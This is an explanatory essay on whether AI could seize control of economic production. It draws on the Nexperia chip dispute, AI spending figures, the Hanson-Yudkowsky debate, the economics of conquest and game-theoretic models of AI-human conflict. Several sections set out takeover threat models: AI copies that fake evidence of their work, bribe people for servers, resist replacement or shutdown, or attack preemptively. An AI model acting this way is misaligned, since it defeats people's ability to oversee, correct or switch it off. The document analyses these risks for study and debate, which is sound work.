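# Could AI Seize Control of Economic Production? Interdependence, Competition and the Evidence

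## What controlling production would mean

In some accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe, a single actor comes to control most of what the world produces. The actor may be an AI system with its own goals, a company that builds AI, or a state that gets far ahead in it. It might use force, or it might simply grow until every other economy is tiny next to its own. Critics find this implausible, arguing that trade benefits both sides, no one can run a modern economy alone, and rivals would resist.

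Whether AI could seize control of economic production depends on who takes control and on what control means. Control of production is, roughly, the power to decide what an economy makes, who makes it and who gets it, and people hold that power in very different ways. Even if no AI system could ever own the world's factories, one might still be able to run them. Likewise, no country today makes everything it needs, but one country might still be able to cut the others off from something they need.

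### Four measures of control

Ownership, the most familiar measure, is legal title to an asset such as a factory, a mine or a patent, with the right to sell it and collect the profit. Direction is the power to decide what those assets do from day to day. A hired manager directs a plant without owning it, and a government at war can order car makers to build tanks. An actor's share of output is the fraction of the world's goods and services it produces. Economists usually measure output with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Cut-off power is the ability to stop other people's production by withholding something they need. It comes from holding a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace.

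One actor often has all four, which makes them easy to confuse. In the autumn of 2025, different actors held them at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September. According to Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025), the government feared that technology would pass to the Chinese parent. Days later Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia's products from China. The block mattered because Nexperia makes most of its chips in Europe but, as Autofile reported, packages about 70 percent of them in China before shipping them around the world.

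So Wingtech owned Nexperia, the Dutch government directed at least its Dutch operations, and Beijing could cut off supply. None of them had a large share of the market's output by revenue. Analysts at S&P Global Mobility, in a note carried by LexisNexis, estimated that Nexperia had only about 5 percent of the market for this type of car chip by revenue, though a much higher share by number of chips. The chips typically cost less than a dollar each. Yet Honda halved production at its Ontario plant and scheduled days of complete shutdown, as Caixin Global (2025) reported.

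The power to cut off supplies can be large, mutual and short-lived at the same time. A supplier with a tiny share of output can stop a car plant, and in this case carmakers feared a stoppage across much of their industry. That had not happened when Tom's Hardware reported that Volkswagen's German plants were still unaffected and that China had announced an end to its export controls. By then the packaging plant was also running short of silicon wafers, because of restrictions on sending them from Europe to China.

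Writers on AI and economic dominance do not all use the same measure. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, is about shares of world output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the gap between two rival economies in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same future. A leader's gap over its nearest rival could widen for years before the leader produced half of the world's output, and the lead of a bloc that already produces more than half could be shrinking.

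### Three kinds of leader

"Leader" here means whichever AI system, company, country or bloc is ahead in AI and might come to dominate production. Each kind would start with different means of control and face different obstacles.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not want. It might act on the economic scale of a country because a trained AI model is a file, and anyone with enough chips can run many thousands of copies at once. If the copies shared a goal, they might work together as a single organisation with no shareholders to satisfy and no staff who could resign, though they may not cooperate so smoothly. Such an AI could not buy the world's factories in its own name, since the law does not treat software as a person who can hold property. It would be more likely to run firms for human owners who no longer follow what it is doing. Its weakness is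 that it starts on machines that belong to someone else, and people can switch them off.

A company can own things, sign contracts and borrow money. In Forethought's version of this case, a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour (thinking work such as design, planning and programming), adjusted for quality. It would still own very little of the world's productive physical capital, which Forethought values at about $400 trillion. Thinking work alone does not produce a car or a house, so the company would have to acquire or build factories and machines before a competitor caught up or a government intervened.

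AI might also direct factories that it did not own. Forethought imagines American AI systems that instruct workers in Germany on how to build robots with existing German machines. The factories and their output would be German, but who got the income would depend on competition between AI companies. A single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, while several competing ones might have to leave most of the gains to the German firms. A monopoly AI company could therefore control production as measured by income, even though Germany controlled it as measured by output.

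A state or bloc of allied states starts with a far larger share of world output. According to Forethought, the United States accounts for about a quarter of it and, together with its allies, more than half. A government also has an army, and it can direct firms by law and forbid them to export. But it often lacks unity of purpose. American companies would want to sell AI abroad even if the US government wanted to keep it in the country, and Forethought expects a company to be better than a country at making only the trades that preserve its lead.

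The categories can overlap. Forethought considers a small group that uses obedient AI systems to seize a government, which would give it a state's resources with discipline closer to a company's. But a result about one kind of leader does not necessarily apply to another. Sytsma's model, for example, assumes that people can deploy advanced AI reliably, and leaves out misaligned systems and loss of control. It may therefore be useful for understanding rivalry between states, but it is much less useful for understanding an AI that has escaped human control.

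### Some terms from economics

In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. A poker game between friends is zero-sum because any money one player wins comes from the others. In a positive-sum situation, both sides can gain, as when a neighbour with too many eggs swaps some for another neighbour's extra tomatoes.

Trade can increase everyone's output, but one actor's share of total output can grow only if another's shrinks. Forethought gives the example of an American government that blocks sales of new technology abroad. This would lower American GDP but raise America's fraction of future world GDP, because other countries would have less to copy. An actor that wants to be rich may therefore accept a trade that an actor that wants to be dominant would refuse. Pointing out that trade benefits both sides is a good reply to worries about actors seeking wealth,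 but a weaker reply to worries about actors seeking dominance.

Comparative advantage means being relatively less bad at one task than at others, and it can make trade worthwhile even with a partner who is better at everything. Suppose Ana can cook a dinner in 30 minutes and clean a kitchen in 40, while her neighbour Ben needs 120 minutes to cook and 60 to clean. If each does their own chores, Ana works for 70 minutes and Ben for 180. If Ana cooks both dinners and Ben cleans both kitchens, she works for 60 minutes and he works for 120. Both save time, even though Ben is slower at both jobs. The gains need not be equal, however, and the example assumes that Ana can't take Ben's kitchen.

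The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination", whether or not the leader chooses to pursue it. Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" is narrower, and describes a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers to others, by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery. It tends to erode a lead because imitating is easier than inventing. When a restaurant invents a popular dish, for example, cooks from nearby restaurants can taste it and serve something similar within a month.

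### How large AI is today

The AI industry is very large, but it is still very small compared with the world economy. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment in 2026, Alphabet (the parent of Google) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to company announcements reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), released in April, forecasts that the world will produce about $126 trillion of goods and services in 2026 at market exchange rates. The four companies' planned spending, about $740 billion in total, is equal to about 0.6 percent of that.

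AI developers' revenue is smaller still. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined revenue was less than 0.1% of world output for a quarter.

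More recent figures use a "run rate", which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing a securities filing, put Anthropic's at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. That is a fifth above the company's average pace in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Together, the two run rates equal about a tenth of one percent of world output. They would have to grow nearly five-hundredfold to equal half of it, even if the rest of the world's output did not grow.

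Comparing revenue with GDP overstates AI developers' share of output, because GDP counts only the value a firm adds to what it buys, and the developers pay much of their income to suppliers of computing power. But the two developers' revenue leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI within their much larger businesses. A company with a small share of world output can still be powerful, as the Nexperia case shows. The four companies' $740 billion is about three quarters of what the United States spends on defence in a year.

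The same accounts show that direction and ownership can be widely separated within the industry. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about eleven times its yearly run rate, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure. The company decides what its models do, but it depends on other firms for much of the infrastructure they run on.

All this money mostly buys work done at a computer. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, now write, test and repair software, and they do a growing part of scientific and mathematical research. They do very little physical work. Factories have used robots for decades, but most repeat fixed movements in a place that people have arranged for them. People still do most of the world's building, mining, driving, farming and repair, including the construction of the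 data centres. Self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and machines that could maintain, reproduce and expand themselves without human labour, does not exist. If a year of the four companies' spending went entirely on factories and machines, it would buy less than 0.2% of the physical capital in Forethought's estimate.

None of this settles how much production AI will control in ten or twenty years, because the argument is largely about how fast such numbers could change.

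### The main positions

Some writers think a capable misaligned AI would have reason to seize the world's productive assets, because taking them would serve its goals better than paying people for their use. Others reply that such an AI would usually gain more from trade than from a risky and destructive fight. Forethought tentatively thinks that a leading country or bloc could likely outgrow everyone else if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and that a single company could conceivably do the same. Economists who start from the history of earlier technologies expect imitation and rival investment to keep control of production dispersed. Sytsma argues that early leads can fade or become lasting dominance, depending on how strongly success in AI leads to further success. Some accept that a leader could in principle pull away, but think it would still need suppliers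 it does not control, or that governments and rival coalitions would stop it first.

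## Why an AI might seize production instead of trading

To seize the world's productive assets, a misaligned AI would need the ability to do so and a reason to prefer seizure to trade. Early writers usually argued for the ability by imagining a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any person, which could break into computers everywhere and invent weapons that no army could counter. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity combined if there were enough of them and they worked together.

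### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky estimated that a very large number of AIs could run at once, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that around 2036 a developer would train a system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Using figures adapted from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

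He treated this as a starting point. The copies could earn money and rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had. Before long they might have an economy of their own as large as the human one.

Karnofsky thought the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, because people could still switch off the machines before then. They might use bribery, threats or honest promises to get people to rent servers and buy property for them. Or they might stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. Either way, the site would legally belong to people, and the authorities would find it hard to see what was wrong. From there the AIs could set up factories and develop weapons, directing production long before they owned any of it.

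Some of Karnofsky's assumptions look more plausible now than they did in 2022. AI agents already do long software and research tasks, so the idea of AI as a remote worker is no longer strange. He also expected people to do most of the work of increasing the number of AIs, because it would be profitable, and the $740 billion that four companies plan to spend this year fits that expectation well.

The number of copies is less certain. Many models now reason at length before they answer, so each task takes more computing power to run. The estimate also assumes that the developer still has the computing power, or the money to rent it, after training. When a reader raised this, Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

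Hundreds of millions of copies would also be hard to hide. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies at perfect efficiency. Running 300 million copies would therefore take 30 million chips, which would draw about 20 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more energy-efficient, but most of the copies would still be in large data centres that people know about and can disconnect, so a hidden headquarters would have to start with far fewer.

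The most important assumption, which Karnofsky adopted for the sake of argument, is that the AIs would share a goal and cooperate against people. He also used it to answer the objection that rival companies and governments, each with their own AI, would keep one another in check. If the AIs all work together, he argued, it doesn't matter who bought them. But AIs with even slightly different goals might come into conflict, as human allies do. Karnofsky thought cooperation reasonably likely because developers build their systems in similar ways, though he didn't claim to know.

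### The choice between trade and takeover

An AI able to seize production would still need a reason to do it. The simplest argument that it would have one comes from a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. In *Dreams of Autarky* and other blog posts from 2008, they disagreed about almost every part of how advanced AI would change the world.

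Yudkowsky imagined a misaligned AI with a decisive lead from a technology nobody else had. It might score 10 on its own goals if it shared the technology and traded, and 1,000 if it took over. He thought it would obviously take over. The AI would not have to dislike people to do this, because an AI that wanted to prove theorems or make paperclips could do more of either with all the world's land, energy and machines than with whatever share it could buy.

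With these payoffs, if a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, trying is the better bet whenever the chance of success is above 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. But Yudkowsky invented the payoffs to make a point. If taking over were worth only 12 instead of 1,000, because the fighting would destroy much of what the AI wanted, the AI would need a chance of success above 83 percent. So the argument depends heavily on how much more an AI could get by force than by trade.

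### The limits of comparative advantage

Economists' standard reason to think that trade would be worth a lot is comparative advantage, which shows that some trade can benefit both sides. Ana gained by trading chores with Ben even though she was faster at both, and an AI that was better than people at everything could likewise gain by hiring them. But comparative advantage doesn't show that the weaker side will earn enough to live on.

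A woman's work might be worth 8 a day to an AI, while she could make only 5 a day working for herself. Any wage between 5 and 8 would leave them both better off. If they agreed on 7, she would gain from the job but still be unable to cover her food, housing and heating, which cost 10 a day. Even if the AI paid her the full 8, she would be 2 short.

Suppose that the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth 50 a day to the AI, which could cover the land with solar panels and computers. If the AI buys in the same market as she does, it can outbid her for them, and her cost of living will rise from 10 towards 50. If it already owns the land, letting her live there in return for all her work means giving up 50 to get 8. If it can take the land by force, losing her labour won't deter it, since at a wage of 7 it makes a profit of only 1 a day from her. The losses it would suffer in fighting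 her and anyone who defended her could still deter it, as could some concern for her in its own goals.

She would be much safer if she owned the land, because she could rent it to the AI for nearly 50 a day and live somewhere cheaper, at least until the AI wanted that land too. But her safety would then depend on courts and police enforcing her ownership. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps what it starts with, which might not be true in a takeover. It also assumes that the trading partners are fixed. An AI that controlled enough resources might use them to build a machine that was a better partner than the woman, and trade with that instead.

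Something like this has happened to horses. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, ploughing fields and pulling wagons, but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Clark writes that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage did not cover the cost of its feed. The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can own land, vote and learn new work.

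The numbers in the example are also deliberately bleak. Most people in rich countries earn far more than they need to survive, and AI may raise their wages for as long as it needs them for work it can't do itself. The example shows only that wages could fall below the cost of living while trade still benefited both sides.

An AI might also acquire people's assets without breaking any law. If it understood people much better than they understood it, it could sell them addictive products or talk them into a series of bad bargains. Each trade would be voluntary, but the AI would eventually own nearly everything.

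### Why people don't trade with ants

People who think a powerful AI would have no use for us sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, took the comparison literally and asked why we don't.

People don't trade with ants, even though ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into a crack. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and might work for $5. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she guesses that a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

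Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, and they can't understand that we would reward them for it. They may not even have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If we could tell them that ants who leave the house will find honey in the garden, they would escape being poisoned and we would be spared the trouble of laying poison. AI can already talk to us, so the main obstacle to trade between humans and ants would not apply to trade between AI and humans.

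Critics reply that an AI could communicate with people and still have little reason to trade with them, because some machine could do any human task with less energy and material. An AI that wanted electricity could explain to people how to pedal a generator and what it would pay them, but it would do better to build a power station. People can communicate fairly well with dogs, yet they breed, train and own them and hardly trade with them at all.

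Grace agrees that at some point people will probably be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to us, but she doubts that this must happen at the same time as AI becomes powerful. Somebody still has to design and build the machines the critics describe, whereas people are already here and trained. Today's AI needs human workers, and an AI could become quite powerful while still needing them. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way, which would be worth something to an AI that would otherwise have to fight them.

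I expect the value of human work to protect people for a while, but that protection would weaken with each job that machines learned to do more cheaply than people.

### What "zero-sum" could mean

Grace also objects to the idea that the strong can steal from the weak instead of trading with them. She writes that this is generally true only in an "imaginary zero-sum world". Critics often say that takeover scenarios assume a zero-sum world, but this can mean several things.

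It might mean that total world output is fixed in the scenarios. The takeover case doesn't depend on that assumption, which would be a bad mistake, since output has grown enormously over the past two centuries. Most people who worry about a takeover expect AI to make output grow faster than ever. In the example above, the land and the woman's work together produce at most 18 a day while she lives there. Once the AI has the land, the land alone produces 50 a day, and she has nothing.

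The objection might instead be that the scenarios treat particular inputs as rivalrous, meaning that one user's gain is another's loss. The scenarios are at least partly right about this. Any number of people can use the same piece of software, but a field under a data centre can't grow wheat, and a power station can't sell the same electricity twice. People can reduce the rivalry by building more power stations, and an AI might put its machines in deserts that nobody wants. The rivalry would become serious if AI's demand for energy and land grew faster than anyone could supply them. Even then, it wouldn't prove that a takeover would follow, because people routinely buy land from each other, and an AI would need some reason to think that taking it was better than buying it.

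Power over other people is the most zero-sum of these. Two countries can both grow richer, but they can't both be stronger than the other. An AI that wanted to be sure nobody could switch it off would have to reduce people's ability to do so, and economic growth wouldn't remove that conflict. Even a struggle over power is rarely zero-sum in everything the two sides care about, though, because both might prefer a deal to a fight that wrecked the data centres and the cities around them.

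### Hanson's warning about total war

In a November 2008 post, *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson worried about people seeing a technology as a fight that only one side can win. He pointed out that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict. Anyone can then describe that conflict as a total war, in which the other side will never compromise and every gain for them is a loss for you. If you believe that, you will refuse to share anything and put all your resources into winning. Hanson called total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because your rivals will notice and do the same.

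Hanson accepted that one group could get far ahead, for example in brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. If one group made the last breakthrough when computers were already much cheaper than human workers, it could become enormously rich. If it also thought it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into military power. But most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. Hanson wanted the firms that developed brain emulation to seek profits and come to depend on one another within that system. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

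Yudkowsky replied that he had never used such an inflammatory phrase, and that whether the winner takes all depends on the technology, whatever people call it. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate even when everyone keeps their discoveries secret. If it is somewhat steeper, a leader that shares nothing can pull away through compound growth, but sharing would prevent this. If there are cliffs, as he thought there were in AI, a single discovery could give one participant the option of taking over, however much everyone had shared before. He argued that expecting a war could cause one only in the middle case.

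Hanson answered that a claim so far outside human experience with technology needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one. AI progress has so far looked more gradual than sudden, with several companies close to the lead. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but it isn't decisive, because the discovery he described might still come.

I think Hanson's warning is strong for states and companies. A government that believes its rival is trying to dominate the world has a reason to try it first. The warning is weaker for a misaligned AI, whose goals might favour a takeover whatever people had said about it. Hanson conceded this for an AI that already saw itself in a total war. But people's attitudes could still matter slightly, because an AI that expected them to destroy it at the first opportunity would have less to lose by acting early.

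### Whether conquest pays

People have argued for more than a century about whether a conqueror can profit from a modern economy. Norman Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, claimed that this was no longer possible. He argued that wealth in an industrial country consists largely of credit and contracts, which depend on trust. An invader who confiscates property destroys that trust and much of the wealth with it, and also harms the invader's own economy because the two economies are closely connected. If the invader respects property instead, the wealth stays with its owners. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. He also noted that investors often trusted small states more than great powers. For example, Belgian government bonds paying 3 percent sold at 96, while German bonds paying the same rate sold at 82.

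Angell argued that war had become useless to the winner, not that it had become impossible. The political scientist Peter Liberman tested this claim in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) by studying the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a conqueror can exploit an industrial society if it is ruthless enough to repress opposition and make the defeated cooperate.

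The clearest evidence comes from occupied France. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates that French payments to Germany were nearly 20 percent of French GDP in 1940, about 37 percent in each of the next two years, and 55.5 percent in 1943. Over the whole occupation, they came to 111 percent of one year's prewar GDP, excluding what German troops looted. By comparison, Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83 percent of one year's GDP, and Germany borrowed more from abroad than it paid in reparations.

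Germany confiscated French wealth through France's credit system, although Angell had thought that confiscation would destroy a country's credit system. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and the Germans used it to buy French goods at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by 50 percent or more. The Vichy government raised the francs through taxes, borrowing and printing money, in roughly equal parts.

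It worked because the French authorities cooperated, thinking this a lesser evil than violent seizure, and their cooperation kept Germany's costs low. The French economy shrank, and the economists' model implies that the payments alone were equivalent to a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. A later version of the study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), describes its estimates as lower bounds. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, the economists concluded that Germany had probably taken about as much as anyone can from a state that is "left intact".

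France may have been an unusually easy case. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Stephen Brooks, 1999) points out that Liberman could study only countries that had been conquered, and that a population that is easy to defeat is probably also easy to exploit. Britain might have been much harder to run if Germany had taken it. The only case from after 1945, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, is the weakest. The Soviet Union spent heavily to keep its hold on the region, and in 1988 its premier was shocked to learn that the subsidies were running at $17 billion a year.

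Liberman also leaves out the cost of winning the war and of any retaliation by other countries. Brooks notes that Liberman readily accepts that conquest is usually unprofitable once those costs are included. Angell was therefore wrong to say that a conqueror can't extract wealth from an industrial country, but he may have been right that starting a war to get it is usually a bad investment.

An AI that still needed human workers would be in roughly the position Germany was in when it occupied France. It would have good reason to leave companies and governments in place and look for people willing to run them on its behalf. Those people might cooperate for the same reasons Vichy did. Factories would stay open and workers would still be paid, but a growing share of what they produced would go to purposes they had not chosen. This would be grim, but the AI would need to keep its workers alive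 and reasonably productive.

Brooks gives reasons to expect such an arrangement to work less well in a knowledge-based economy. Skilled people can flee, and machines are worth less without the workers who know how to run them. Investors won't risk money on new ideas where a conqueror might take the profits, which is close to Angell's point about credit. These obstacles apply to human skill, but if the skill is in an AI model, a thief with a copy of the file and enough chips has all of that skill. The model can't leave the country or refuse, out of patriotism, to work.

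An AI that could run industry without people would avoid most of these problems. It would not need bankers, and a collapse of credit would not hurt it if it wanted only land, energy and machines. It would also lack Germany's reason for leaving France intact, which was that a working France was worth more to the Germans than an empty one. They were more ruthless in exploiting the Slavic countries, which Hitler planned to clear of their people. For an AI that did not need human work, the main economic reason for restraint would be what it would lose by fighting.

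## Why trade might pay an AI better than seizure

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, thinks an AI would usually lose more than it gained by fighting. In posts and comments online, he has argued that war is riskier and more wasteful than compromise for any two sides that are rational, well informed and able to negotiate, whatever each of them wants. An AI could therefore leave people in peace without sharing their values. It could take a job, save its wages and buy what it wanted, and if it was far more capable than anyone else, it would earn more. A plot to take over the world might fail, and any ally the AI recruited might reveal it.

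People own nearly all the world's capital, so Barnett thinks they could live comfortably on the income from it even if nobody needed their work. He says most people he asks expect genetically engineered humans, or copies of human brains running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans instead of conquering them. When he asks why AI should be different, they usually answer that the engineered humans would share our values. But economists often model war between sides that don't care about each other, and most disputes in those models still end without fighting. Barnett doesn't think this makes AI safe. He has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, assuming AI transforms the world this century.

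### The price of peace

Barnett's argument relies on the bargaining model of war from political science, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose an AI and humanity both want the same 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. If the AI had a 70 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 56 to the AI and 24 to humanity, and both would do better with any split that gave the AI between 56 and 76. The stronger AI would get a larger share but would still have no reason to fight.

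People might get very little from the settlement, however, because their share can't exceed what the AI would expect to lose by fighting them. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only one of the 100 units, it would not accept less than about 98, leaving people with 2 at most. By comparison, farms and pastures alone now take up about a third of the world's land.

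The model also assumes that the two sides agree on each side's chance of winning. If the AI thinks it has a 90 percent chance and people think they have a 50 percent chance, the AI will hold out for 72 and people for 40, which together exceed the total to be divided. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI. No one has fought a war of this kind, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Both sides might also bluff, and some people may find it hard to believe that an AI could be more than a tool.

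Even if people and an AI agree about the odds of winning a war, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning today but will have only a 20 percent chance in five years, because AI is improving. War is worth 56 to them now but will be worth only 16 then. The AI could promise to leave them 60 permanently, but in five years it could insist on changing the terms. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they are ahead, and an AI that expects them to has a reason to attack first. A deal that gave people a reliable off switch would create the same problem in reverse, because the AI could then no longer hold them to the rest of the deal.

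Goldstein therefore concludes that war between AI and humanity is relatively likely, even though both would lose by it. His argument doesn't refute Barnett's, which covers only parties that are well informed and can make binding agreements. But on Goldstein's account, trust matters as much as the losses from fighting.

### Why both sides would attack

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have also looked for a way to create that trust. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but might lose. It begins with current law, under which the company that made an AI owns it and may retrain or delete it as it likes.

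A company has good reason to replace an AI that is even partly misaligned. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, and the owner can run only one of them on the same chips. An AI that understood this would want to prevent its replacement. It would need to make sure that nobody could ever switch it off, because the police and perhaps the army would side with the company. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

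Salib and Goldstein show the choice in a table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is what the AI gets and the second is what people get. For people, "attack" covers anything that would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

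If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. Here the two payoffs total 6,000 if neither side attacks and 2,000 if both do. Critics who say that takeover scenarios assume a zero-sum world are therefore wrong about this one. They are right that both sides would gain from peace, which would give each of them three times as much as war. But the sides still fight, because neither can rely on the other not to attack.

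The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side and a surprise attack still 5,000, each would hold back as long as it expected the other to. They also assume that an AI can fight back, which today's systems can't. Companies routinely retire old models, and Salib and Goldstein accept that people can still do this safely.

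One remedy would be to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted. Suppose this right gives an AI that obeys its owners 1,500 instead of nothing, and people get 3,500 from its work instead of 5,000. The AI now prefers obedience to war, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. This prevents war, but the result is fragile. If a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack.

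An AI would also have trouble trusting people to honor such a right. The right is roughly zero-sum, since the owner gives up whatever protection the AI gains, and people might withdraw it as soon as it became burdensome.

### How contracts could change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as companies already can. A contract in which an AI and humanity agreed not to destroy each other would be of little use, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

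Both sides gain from a bargain like this only if each can rely on the other to keep it. Without a court to enforce it, an AI would have little reason to design the vaccine, because its owner could confiscate the payment.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, and it ends all trade. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, so an AI that can count on people to trade at least that many times does better by trading than by attacking.

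This calculation gives distant payoffs the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would only increase the number of bargains needed, but for an impatient enough AI, no number would be enough. An endless series of bargains worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 only if the AI discounts each bargain by less than 0.06 percent relative to the one before. With one bargain a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at about 80 percent of today's or more, which seems quite possible, but with one a year it would have to be almost perfectly patient. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that trades constantly with millions of people than for one that makes occasional large deals.

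Even when trade is possible, both sides may still attack. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Suppose each side chooses only once and a future of trade is worth 6,000 to each. The AI then does better by trading only if it thinks the chance that people will trade is above one in two. If trade is worth 15,000, any chance above one in eleven is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could exploit the AIs at that stage, so giving up some of the gains to them would show good faith.

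Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, who found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. But peace also makes trade easier, which may explain part of the link. Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem in an experiment that gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. Those given the chance became more likely to vote for peace. However, voting is very different from deciding to go to war, and all of this evidence is about humans, who can't copy themselves or replace their trading partners with machines.

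### What Salib and Goldstein concede

Salib and Goldstein think their proposal would not restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. If the first AI that people consider for rights is that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think moderately powerful AIs will probably come first and may be common for some time.

Salib and Goldstein also accept that the arrangement fails if people have nothing left to sell. Trade may not pay people enough to live on, as with the woman whose land was worth more to an AI than her work. They think this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to survive and their work frees the chips for more valuable uses. If it is short of energy, it will avoid spending any on keeping people alive. They suggest that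 a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the limit again. But it might also solve a chip shortage by building more factories, and the new chips would need energy.

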